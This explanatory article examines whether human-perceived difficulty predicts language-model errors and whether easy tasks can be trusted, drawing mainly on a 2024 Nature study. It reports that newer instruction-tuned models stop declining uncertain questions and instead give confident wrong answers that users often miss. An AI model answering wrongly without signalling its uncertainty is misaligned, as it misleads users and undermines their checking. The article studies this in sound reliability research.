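# Can task difficulty predict language-model errors, and is any range of easy tasks safe to trust?

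## The two questions: predicting errors from difficulty, and trusting the easy tasks

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make mistakes, so users need a way to decide which answers to check. Task difficulty is the obvious guide, because a person who can solve hard problems in a subject can usually solve the easy ones, and it is natural to expect the same of a model.

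Simple addition shows how that expectation can fail. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) begins with a short history of language models doing sums. Early models failed at additions as simple as 20 + 183, and failed so often that nobody used them as calculators. A few generations later, models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which gave people a reason to start relying on them. In the study's example, a user then types "Add 3913 and 92" and gets a wrong answer (the right one is 4005), but gets the right answer after typing "3913 + 92 =" or sending the original words again. The study doesn't attribute this example to any particular model. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that three models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still made errors when adding two whole numbers.

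### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, as MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* explains (GPT-3 is a model OpenAI released in 2020). Given the text "Q: What is 134 plus 266? A:", the model estimates which continuations are probable instead of using a built-in calculator. If training has gone well, the most probable continuation is 400.

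A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives sampling as the ordinary reason ChatGPT can answer the same question differently. In simplified terms, if a model gives the correct sum, "4005", a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest over other numbers, about one in ten identical requests will return a wrong sum.

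A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable, but the output of commercial services still varies. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest cause is that a service processes many users' requests together, in batches of varying size. The batch size affects the order in which the computer adds intermediate results. Because the computer rounds at each step, a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which token is most probable.

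Wording also matters for the more basic reason that different words give the model a different text to continue, and so different probabilities. A person reads "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" as the same question. MIT CSAIL speculates that a plainly worded request may fail because its form does not prompt the right behaviour, or because it leaves the task unclear. In many programming languages, for instance, a plus sign between two strings of text joins them, which would turn 3913 and 92 into 391392. A few worked examples before the question can remove that ambiguity. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and asked each model every question in 15 phrasings, which they took from or modelled on sources such as textbooks, exams and the internet.

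How a model responds to a question also depends on what its developers did after the first round of training. A base model has only been trained to predict text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to do what users ask. Developers show it examples of good responses or use people's judgements of its answers to steer it (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and some add filters on the output. The chatbots that the public uses are instruction-tuned. Zhou and colleagues call base models "raw" and instruction-tuned models "shaped-up". Some developers release both versions of one network, as Meta did with LLaMA-2-70b and LLaMA-2-70b-chat, so researchers can separate the effect of the later training from the effect of size.

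### What an accuracy figure counts

One wrong sum is weak evidence about a model, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. The addition benchmark in the *Nature* study contains 3,142 sums, with numbers of up to 100 digits. Each sum is phrased 15 ways, so each model gives 47,130 answers.

Scoring replies on that scale requires a program. Bie and colleagues remove the commas and compare the correct sum with the closest run of digits in the reply. If the sum is 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" would count as correct. The rule is deliberately lenient, and a stricter one would produce a lower figure from the same replies.

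An accuracy figure is also an average, so it doesn't show where the errors fall. A model that fails only on the longest tenth of the sums scores 90%, and so does a model that fails one sum in ten at every length. A user could avoid the first model's errors by keeping to short sums, but this would not lower the second model's error rate.

Plain accuracy hides something else, because a reply that is not correct need not be wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore sort responses into three outcomes:

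- **Correct:** the model gives the right answer, here 4005.
- **Avoidant:** the model gives no answer. It may decline, hedge or explain why it will not reply, or it may produce text that has nothing to do with the question.
- **Incorrect:** the model gives a wrong answer, such as 3995.

Avoidance therefore includes more than abstention, in which the model deliberately declines to answer because it may be wrong. The difference between avoidant and incorrect replies matters to users because they can see that an avoidant reply has failed, but usually can't see that an incorrect one has. If two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, and one avoids the remaining 30 while the other answers them wrongly, their accuracy is identical. The study therefore also counts "prudent" responses, which are either correct or avoidant. On that measure, the model that avoids the 30 questions scores 100% and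 the other scores 70%.

### Two separate questions

Human-perceived difficulty is people's estimate of how likely an average person is to fail a given item. Researchers who sort a benchmark by this measure can ask two questions. The first, about prediction, is whether accuracy falls as difficulty rises, which they can answer by comparing harder items with easier ones. The second, about trust, is whether accuracy on the easy items is high enough for a user to stop checking the answers. That depends only on how many errors the model makes on those items.

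Suppose an invented model answers 3,000 questions, a thousand at each of three levels.

| Human-perceived difficulty | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 970 | 10 | 20 |
| Medium | 800 | 50 | 150 |
| Hard | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Difficulty predicts this model's errors very well. Accuracy drops from 97% to 80% to 40% as the questions get harder, and wrong answers are 25 times as common on the hard questions as on the easy ones. Yet 20 of the easy answers are wrong, and they look just like the correct ones. An office that sends the model a thousand such questions a day and uses every answer would let through about 20 errors daily. That may be fine for a pub quiz but clearly not for drug doses, so we can't judge whether accuracy is high enough until someone states a tolerance for errors. A safe operating region is a set of tasks, identifiable in advance, on which undetected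 errors stay below that tolerance.

Conversely, if a model gave one wrong answer in 100,000 at every level of difficulty, difficulty would not predict its errors, but most people could still trust it with both easy and hard work. Even a very strong correlation between difficulty and error therefore cannot show that easy tasks are safe, and a few mistakes on easy tasks do not show that difficulty is a poor guide to where errors are concentrated. For the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but errors persisted on easy items, leaving no "safe zone" (Universitat Politècnica de València press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*).

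### Two senses of calibration

Much of the literature on trusting models is about calibration, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. Both come from the idea that a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain.

Confidence calibration applies this test to the model. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The confidence may be a figure the model writes out or one researchers extract from its internal probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used internal probabilities in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it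 assigned to "true".

The other sense is whether a user's confidence in the model matches how often the model is right. Steyvers and colleagues also measured this, by showing participants a question with the model's explanation of its answer and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. The participants never saw the model's internal probability. In an example illustrating the method, the model gives answer C a probability of 0.46, a reader of its explanation gives it 0.95, and the correct answer is A. A model could therefore have excellent confidence calibration while its users were badly mistaken about it, because they don't see its probabilities.

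Users' confidence affects whether they give a model a task and, later, whether they check its answer. Before they see an answer, one of the few things they can judge by is how difficult the task looks. Once they have read it, fluent wording and a long explanation can also sway them.

Good calibration in either sense still leaves a gap, because it concerns rates. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which particular answers are errors, an ability it calls discrimination. The invented model above gave 990 answers to its easy questions and got 970 right. If it attached a confidence of 98% to every one of them, its calibration would be almost perfect, and the user would be no closer to finding the 20 bad ones. (The *Nature* study also has a "calibrated" difficulty scale. There the word means that the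 researchers fitted their measures of difficulty to people's estimates, and it has no connection with confidence.)

### Why errors on easy tasks matter

Benchmarks fix the questions in advance, but in ordinary use people choose what to ask based on what they think the model can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) includes this choice in its definition of performance. Let *t*(*x*) be 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 otherwise. Benchmark accuracy is the sum of *p*(*x*)*t*(*x*) over all questions, where *p*(*x*) is the fixed weight of question *x*. Performance in use replaces *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x*|*f*), the probability that a person brings question *x* to model *f*. This probability depends on the model because people judge it by the answers they have already seen. Someone who watches a model answer college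 physics questions may conclude that it can do elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about Japanese literature.

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show that a more capable model can therefore give its user a lower share of correct answers. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good as the first on every question. But a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus may well use it for all three subjects, and with a hundred questions in each, it would get 200 out of 300 right. The first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, would get 100 out of 100.

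There is good evidence that people reason from difficulty in this way. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, paid participants to predict whether ChatGPT would solve problems from a standardized school mathematics test. Participants expected less of ChatGPT on problems that more people had failed, but their expectations fell only about half as steeply as when they made predictions about another person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

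People plausibly check easy answers least, but this is an inference, since Dreyfuss and Raux measured predictions and delegation but not checking. Checking 3913 + 92 means doing the sum, so a user who checks every easy sum saves no work by delegating it. On a hard task, the user expects errors and has a reason to check. If people do check easy answers least, errors on easy tasks are the most likely to go unnoticed.

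Evidence is mixed on whether people lose more trust in a model when it fails at easy tasks than when it fails at hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux found that participants lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy problem. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar effect on use but did not find it. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid real money for the chance to use the tool. More errors led to lower bids, but bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). Each participant saw errors at only one end of the difficulty scale and could learn the pattern, so scattered errors might have bothered them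 more. Still, it would be unwise to count on users to stop trusting a model on easy tasks after seeing it fail at a few.

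## How human-perceived difficulty is measured

Users judge a task's difficulty by eye, but researchers who want to compare a model's accuracy on easy and hard items need a number for each item. Work on language models uses at least six kinds of number and calls all of them difficulty. For the sum 3913 + 92, they would be:

| Measure | What researchers record for 3913 + 92 |
|---|---|
| Expected failure | The percentage of average people that participants think would get it wrong |
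| Observed failure | The percentage of people who do get it wrong |
| Time | How long people take to work it out |
| Features of the item | Two carries, or four digits in the longer number |
| Author's label | "Easy", or a school year |
| Model results | How often one or more models get it wrong |

Human-perceived difficulty refers only to how much failure people expect, which can differ a good deal from how much is observed. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The puzzle looks trivial, but many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents when it costs 5. Informed judges can predict failure better. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman et al., 2026) found strong correlations between human-assigned difficulty scores for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and how people performed on them.

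Papers do not always distinguish expected failure from observed failure. *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures*, an evaluation of chatbots on a German medical exam, uses "human-perceived" for a five-point scale derived from user data on AMBOSS, a study platform. Those data probably reflect how users performed, not how hard they expected the questions to be. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* is clearer. It measures difficulty by the share of students who answered each question correctly, and labels a question "human-hard" if at most 30% did. Its separate "model-hard" set contains questions that at least two of the leading models missed.

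Time measures something different again, since a long sum without carries takes a long time but has no difficult step. In *Simulating Problem Difficulty in Arithmetic Cognition Through Dynamic Connectionist Models* (2019), 90 students were given sums with different numbers of carries. Every number had four digits, so length could not explain any difference in time. People also seem to consider both effort and risk when they judge difficulty. In *Explaining intuitive difficulty judgments by modeling physical effort and risk* (2019), which studied structures made of toy blocks, a model combining effort with the risk of collapse matched people's estimates better than either factor alone.

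Features are the easiest measure to collect because a program can count them, but a plausible feature may have little to do with difficulty. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) tested this in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, using a task in which people label how one sentence relates to another. Sentence length, word rarity and readability scores had almost no correlation with how much people disagreed about the right label, and the surface features together explained less than 5% of the variation in disagreement. They also poorly predicted which items were hard for three small, older models to learn, whereas human disagreement did align with the models' difficulty. This is only one dataset, but it is a good reason to check a feature against people's judgements before using it as a measure of difficulty.

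Difficulty measured from a model's results is specific to that model and how it is run. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, ask a model the same question 5 or 50 times, depending on the model, and record the share of correct answers. They found that this success rate carried different information from human difficulty, and that the two diverged further when a model reasoned for longer. Asking a model to guess what people will find hard is also no substitute for measuring human difficulty. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* describes a test of more than 20 models on medical, English and SAT exam questions. The models' estimates barely matched the difficulty students experienced in field tests.

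### Item response theory

A failure rate depends on who attempted the item. If 60% of a school's best mathematicians solve one problem and 60% of all its pupils solve another, the problem given to the best mathematicians is probably harder. Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, allows for this by estimating each item's difficulty and each solver's ability together. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

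P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the solver's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the solver has a 50% chance of answering correctly. *a* controls how sharply that chance changes with ability. If *a* is 1, a solver one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance and a solver one unit below has a 27% chance. If *a* is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%.

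Researchers fit the model to a table of who answered which items correctly. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable, so nobody has to say beforehand which items are hard. Only the difference between *θ* and *b* affects the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and researchers often set it at the average ability. Lugoloobi and colleagues use about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, whose difficulties were estimated this way from students' results and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

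The formula assumes that, as long as *a* is positive, every solver's chance of success falls as *b* rises. If a solver regularly gets hard items right and easy ones wrong, the formula can only account for the pattern as chance. Pooling people and models in one analysis does not help, because each item gets a single *b*, even if it is easy for people and hard for models. Difficulty estimated from students' results therefore describes those students, and researchers have to test whether it also describes a model.

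### How the *Nature* study chose its measures

Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure people's expectations because people rely on them when deciding what to give a model. They ran an online survey, S1, with participants recruited through Prolific and paid £9 an hour. Most participants were not experts in the subjects covered. The survey recorded how difficult participants thought the items were and how well they did on them, so the researchers could compare perceived difficulty with performance and self-confidence. The result of that comparison, the number of participants and the wording of the questions are only in the article's supplementary notes.

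The study's five benchmarks contain more than 9,000 items. For four of the benchmarks, the researchers considered several proxies (features a program can calculate for any item) and chose the one that correlated best with the expectations in S1. The science questions already had human difficulty ratings, so the researchers combined two of those instead.

| Benchmark | Task | Measure chosen | Lowest and highest scores among the published examples |
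|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers | Number of carries | 35.25 and 98.67 |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word | Number of letters | 18.42 and 96.78 |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | Inverse of city popularity | 91.66 and 99.87 |
| Science | Answer a multiple-choice question | Human ratings | 37.02 and 99.97 |
| Transforms | Extract, reorder or reformat information | Word counts and edit distance | 39.49 and 64.76 |

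Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. One item in the transforms benchmark asks for the domain of the email address double07@MI6.gov.uk. Getting the answer means deleting the nine characters up to and including the @ sign, so the edit distance is 9. The researchers combined this distance with the number of words in the input and output.

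A proxy chosen for its fit with human expectations can leave out factors that affect performance. Under the chosen measure, all five-letter anagrams have the same difficulty, although an anagram's difficulty also depends on how common the word is and how thoroughly its letters are scrambled.

The last step converts all five measures to one scale from 0 to 100, which the study calls calibrated difficulty. A score of 70 means that people expect 70% of average people to fail. For each measure, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used in item response theory, to the participants' estimates. The fitted curve converts a sum's number of carries into a score, so no one has to rate that particular sum.

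### Working through the addition scale

The article's three examples are enough to recover its curve for addition, which it does not print. The sum 24427 + 7120 has one carry, from 4 + 7 in the thousands column, and a calibrated difficulty of 35.25. A sum with three carries scores 65.04, and one with nine scores 98.67.

The calculation is easier in log-odds. If *p* is the expected chance of failure, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 50%. The three scores become about −0.61, 0.62 and 4.31. They lie on a straight line:

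log-odds of expected failure = −1.22 + 0.61 × number of carries

We calculated this line and the scores derived from it; the study does not report them. Each extra carry multiplies the odds of expected failure by about 1.85. The sum 3913 + 92 has two carries, one from the tens column and one from the hundreds, so its log-odds are about zero and its score is about 50. A sum with five carries scores about 86, and a sum with none scores about 23. The three published points fit the line so well because the researchers generated them from a curve of this kind, so the fit does not show how closely participants' own estimates followed the curve.

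A score of 50 for 3913 + 92 is surprisingly high. It implies that people expect half of average people to get the sum wrong, although most adults could presumably do it with pencil and paper. Participants may have had mental arithmetic in mind, or may have underestimated other people's arithmetic. The study uses this sum as an example of one that a user would expect a model to handle, yet it falls in the middle of the difficulty scale. Users may expect more of a computer than of an average person, and a scale of human failure does not measure that difference.

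The addition scale also has no scores near zero. Any sum without carries gets the minimum score of 23, whether it is 2 + 2 or a sum of two 50-digit numbers. High scores bunch together. With random digits, roughly half the columns produce a carry, so a sum whose shorter number has 20 digits will usually score about 99, and one whose shorter number has 50 digits can score only slightly higher. Zhou and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the scores, particularly small differences between them.

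The lowest difficulty scores also differ between benchmarks. Among the published examples, a question about the largest city near Toronto scores 91.66, so even a question about a very well-known place can count as extremely hard. The easiest published anagram, "efe" (fee), scores 18.42. "Easy" can therefore mean either below an absolute score, such as 25, or among the lowest-scoring items in a particular benchmark, and a result for one may not apply to the other.

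The science scores make more sense as a measure of how few people would know the answer than of how few would answer correctly. One chemistry question with four options scores 99.97. Read literally, that means people expect only three in 10,000 average people to get it right, even though random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The researchers do correct the models' results for guessing.

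### Where people's sense of difficulty misleads

A measure of difficulty that suits people can miss what makes an item hard for a model, even in addition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined two measures, the number of carries and the length of the longest chain of neighbouring columns through which a carry passes. In 3913 + 92, the carry from the tens column causes another in the hundreds, which makes a chain of two. Neither measure fully ordered the sums by difficulty for the models tested.

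A child can count the letters in a word by pointing at them, but a language model receives the word as tokens, which may each contain several letters. To count the r's in "strawberry", the model has to spell out the word or have learned which letters its tokens contain. Such tasks can therefore be easy for people but hard for models. The mental effort a task takes people is also an unreliable guide to its difficulty for models. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use in experiments because they cost people effort. The models could solve most of them accurately and at negligible cost, but a few were hard to automate.

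An expected human failure rate near zero also doesn't show whether a model can handle the form of the input. People may find a clock face easy to read, but a text-only model cannot read a picture of one, and a model that accepts images has to work out the angles of the hands and tell the hour hand from the minute hand.

Different models also have difficulty with different things. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 28 configurations of models from three families on 58 word puzzles with rules about individual letters. Differences between families were larger than the gain from making a model eight times bigger within a family. Every model was given the same puzzles, so a single human difficulty score for each puzzle could not explain those differences.

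There is more reason to include such tasks in a test of human-perceived difficulty when the study asks whether users can trust a model with easy work, because users don't see tokens and have no reason to think that counting letters is special. A study of arithmetic or reasoning ability could reasonably leave them out, since they exploit a quirk of how models read text. The anagram benchmark includes tasks of this kind. In a follow-up collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues show OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambling the 19 letters of "electroluminescence" but turning "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On the anagram scale, five letters score about 32 and 19 letters about 99, by our arithmetic.

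### Easy for whom?

A difficulty score also depends on whose expectations or results it reflects. Zhou and colleagues used the same general population for all their benchmarks so that the scores would be comparable. They acknowledge that this produces high scores in specialist subjects, where most people could not answer many of the questions. The chemistry question that scores 99.97 is about the missing reagents in a reaction. A chemist might consider it routine, and is also more likely than most people to ask a model about it. She would decide whether to trust the answer by her own sense of the question's difficulty, which could be very different from the score.

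Medical exams have the opposite limitation. A question that most students answer correctly is easy for people who have spent years studying medicine, but an average person might barely understand it. Errors on such questions matter to a doctor who considers them basic, but they are weak evidence of how models perform on tasks that the general public finds easy.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons with "human level" often mislead because the human results come from a narrow population. It proposes calibrating test items to the whole world's population, so that each level on a scale corresponds to that population's probability of success. This would make results from different tests easier to compare. But a hospital choosing which questions its doctors can safely give to a model would still need to know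 what those doctors consider easy, which a world average would not show.

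## The 2024 Nature study: accuracy falls with difficulty, but errors remain on easy items

Zhou and colleagues used their difficulty scale to test 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. The models made more errors as difficulty rose, but they also made errors on easy items. The only near-perfect results were GPT-4's answers to easy science questions. *Nature* published the study in September 2024, more than a year after the newest of these models came out.

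### What the researchers tested

The models came from three families.

| Family | Developer | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | 4: GPT-3 ada, babbage, curie and davinci | 6: text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, GPT-3.5-turbo, and two versions of GPT-4 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 7: four sizes of LLaMA and three of LLaMA-2 | 3: LLaMA-2-chat in the same three sizes |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open scientific collaboration | 6 sizes of BLOOM | 6: BLOOMz in the same sizes |

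Nine of the instruction-tuned models, three from LLaMA-2 and six from BLOOM, have a base model with the same initial training data and design. The GPT family has no such pairs, but it had led the field for several years.

The five benchmarks contain 3,142 sums, 2,341 questions about cities, 1,570 anagrams, 730 transforms (ten examples of each of 73 tasks) and 1,544 multiple-choice science questions. Of the science questions, 1,000 come from OpenBookQA, a collection on basic science, and 544 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

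Each model answered 15 phrasings of every question, at temperature 0 and without a system prompt (standing instructions a developer can place before the user's question). This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to grade by hand, so the researchers wrote rules for a program to classify them as correct, avoidant or incorrect.

They then ranked each benchmark's items by difficulty, divided them into 30 groups of equal size, and calculated the share of each outcome in every group. Each group of sums contains about 105 items, or nearly 1,600 responses per model, while each group of transforms contains only about 24 items. The easiest group of anagrams contains only three-letter words, because the researchers drew 100 words of that length and a group holds about 52.

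### Accuracy at each level of difficulty

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for all the models. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which reaches −1 when one quantity falls every time the other rises. The correlations were strong except for the BLOOM models on addition. People's expectations therefore help predict where these models make more errors, even though the difficulty scale was fitted to judgements about human failure.

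Even so, the models made many errors on the easiest items. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level, with science scores corrected for lucky guesses. The GPT models' failures on simple items were clearest in anagrams, city questions and transforms.

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Average accuracy can therefore rise a lot without helping people who ask only simple questions. For example, if a hypothetical model gets 90% of easy items, 60% of medium items and 20% of hard items right, and its successor gets 90%, 80% and 50%, the average across the three levels rises from 57% to 73%, but one easy answer in ten is still wrong.

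Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons for this pattern. Developers have tended to train models on larger collections of text with more difficult examples, and those examples may dominate the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Developers also want high benchmark scores, which models can achieve by solving more hard items even if they still fail some easy ones. The study did not test either explanation.

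GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy to medium-difficulty science questions. Most of these were probably from OpenBookQA, since its questions make up nearly two-thirds of the benchmark and people presumably rate them easier than graduate-level ones. This is the study's best evidence that a model can become dependable over a wide range of easy items. But OpenBookQA had been public since 2018, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the questions in training. Memorized answers are less likely on the addition, anagram and city benchmarks, which the researchers created themselves. "Almost perfect" could also mean an error rate closer to 1% or to 5%, a difference that would matter a great deal to someone using the answers unchecked.

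### Difficulty concordance is not correlation

As the LLaMA results show, accuracy can correlate strongly with difficulty even when a model makes errors at every level. The researchers therefore also measured difficulty concordance, which is how closely a model's results resemble a step. A perfectly concordant model solves every task up to some difficulty and fails every task beyond it. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) introduced this measure as "generality" in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* and applied it to people, animals and machines.

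The invented models below show how concordance differs from correlation. Each faces ten equal groups of items, in order of difficulty.

| Model | Accuracy, from easiest group to hardest | Average | Rank correlation | Concordance | Groups without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% in five groups, then 0% in five | 50% | −0.87 | 100 | 5 |
| B | 95%, 85%, 75% and so on down to 5% | 50% | −1 | 77 | 0 |
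| C | 100% in three groups, then about 29% in seven | 50% | −0.80 | 76 | 3 |
| D | 50% in every group | 50% | Undefined | 67 | 0 |
| E | 2% in every group | 2% | Undefined | 88 | 0 |

Model B's accuracy falls at every step, so its rank correlation with difficulty is a perfect −1. Model A's accuracy falls only once, and the ties on either side of the drop weaken its correlation to about −0.87. But a user would want A for easy work, because it makes no errors in the five easier groups. B gets 5% of the easiest items wrong, so it has no safe group at any tolerance below 5%.

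To calculate concordance, let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of items of difficulty *h* that the model gets right, with *h* running from 0 to 1. Two quantities summarize this curve:

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

M = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Ψ is the area under the accuracy curve. M weights each success by its difficulty, so for a given Ψ it is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest items. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues combine them into a quantity called spread, and define generality as its reciprocal:

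spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / spread

For model A, Ψ is 0.5 and M is 0.125, so the spread is √(0.25 − 0.25), or zero, and generality is infinite. For model B, Ψ is also 0.5 but M is 0.1675, so the spread is about 0.29 and generality is about 3.4. Zhou and colleagues convert generality, *x*, to a score from 0 to 100 with the formula 100*x*/(*x* + 1), which gives A 100 and B 77. If *h* ran from 0 to 100 instead, B would score only about 3, so concordance scores are comparable only if they use the same difficulty scale.

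Concordance doesn't show whether a model has a safe range, either. Model C makes no errors in its three easiest groups, but it has a slightly lower concordance score than B, which makes errors in all of them. The *Nature* study's evidence about safe ranges therefore comes from the error rates in individual groups, and the concordance scores at best summarize the overall pattern.

The measure also automatically gives a high concordance score to a model that fails at almost everything. Difficulty doesn't affect the accuracy of model D or model E, but E scores 88 and D scores 67. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalized version, running from −1 to 1, which gives both models 0. The conversion formula in the *Nature* study only makes sense for the unnormalized version. This affects one of the study's main comparisons, in which Zhou and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models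 were correct more often than base models but less concordant with human difficulty. Some of the base models' apparent advantage in concordance may come from their low accuracy. This would not affect the finding that errors remained on easy items.

People don't have perfect concordance either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 maze puzzles of varying difficulty, and their average normalized concordance was 0.31. About 13% had negative scores, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. The *Nature* study reports concordance only for models, so it does not establish that models are less concordant than people on the same tasks.

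### From no answer to a wrong answer

A model that makes errors could still be safe to use if it declined to answer whenever it was likely to be wrong. But in the GPT models that Zhou and colleagues tested, this avoidance fell steeply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, and wrong answers increasingly took its place. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA family changed in the same direction, but less sharply. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all* quotes an interview with José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the study. "They are answering almost everything these days," he said, adding that this meant more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

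To track the change, the researchers calculated the proportion of a model's failures that were wrong answers rather than avoided questions. They call this ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Suppose an older model gets 20 of 100 questions right, avoids 70 and gets 10 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Wrong answers rise from 10 of 80 failures (12.5%) to 35 of 40 (87.5%). The share of prudent responses, which are either correct or avoidant, falls from 90% to 65%, even though the newer model gives three times as many right answers.

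The newer model gives 40 more right answers than its predecessor and 25 more wrong ones. Whether that makes it "less reliable", as the study's title puts it, depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If avoiding a question does no harm, the newer model is the better choice as long as a wrong answer does less than 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The matched pairs and the GPT base models helped the researchers separate the effect of size from that of later training. They plotted the outcomes against the computation used in initial training, which varied more than a thousandfold. Instruction-tuned models avoided far fewer questions than base models but gave many more wrong answers. Larger models were correct more often, but their share of wrong answers did not fall, and among base models it rose considerably. The shares of correct and wrong answers can both rise when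 models avoid fewer questions.

This comparison makes the base models look more cautious than they were, because much of their avoidance was a failure to respond to the question. A base model that continues a sum with another sum, for example, has not recognized that it may be wrong. When instruction-tuned models avoided a question, they more often explained that they did not know the answer. The researchers call this a positive trend, but it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

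Even accidental avoidance protects users, since they can see that they have not received an answer. The objection is also weaker for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, because OpenAI had trained both to follow instructions and avoidance still fell between them.

Ideally, a model would avoid answering more often as questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues found only weak and scattered signs of this, such as in the last three GPT models on anagrams, city questions and science. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off, and it rarely rose faster than the rate of wrong answers. There was therefore no safe range among the hard questions either, because the models didn't consistently decline to answer them. In the study's second survey, people checking the answers often missed the errors.

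### Whether better wording removes the errors

The error rate at each level is an average over 15 phrasings, so a few poor phrasings could account for the failures on easy items. If so, users could avoid those failures by wording their questions carefully. To check this, Zhou and colleagues plotted each phrasing separately. They also calculated prompting stability, which is the average of two probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The first is the probability that a question answered correctly in one phrasing is also answered correctly in another. The second is the probability that a question not answered correctly in one phrasing also fails in another.

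High stability makes a model's errors more predictable, but not less frequent. Two models with the same accuracy can have very different stability. Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right in every phrasing and the remaining 10% wrong in every phrasing. Its stability is 100. A second model gets each question right in 90% of its phrasings. Its stability is 0, because success with one phrasing doesn't make success with the next more likely. A user could catch most of the second model's errors by asking each question several ways and taking the most common answer, but this wouldn't help with the first model.

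The base GPT models and all the LLaMA models were very sensitive to wording, even for addition. GPT-3 davinci and the base LLaMA models could solve some easy items only when the researchers phrased the prompts carefully. Instruction-tuned models were generally more stable, especially in the GPT family, but wording still affected their results on some easy and some hard items.

Some phrasings also produced fewer errors on hard items but more on easy ones, so a user who chooses a phrasing because it works on hard questions might get worse results on easy ones. The researchers had no data on how often people use each phrasing, so their averages may differ from the error rates users see. Later models are still sensitive to wording. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), Qwen3-32B scored 69.2% on one type of instruction by ordinary accuracy but 12.0%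 on a measure of reliability over ten tries.

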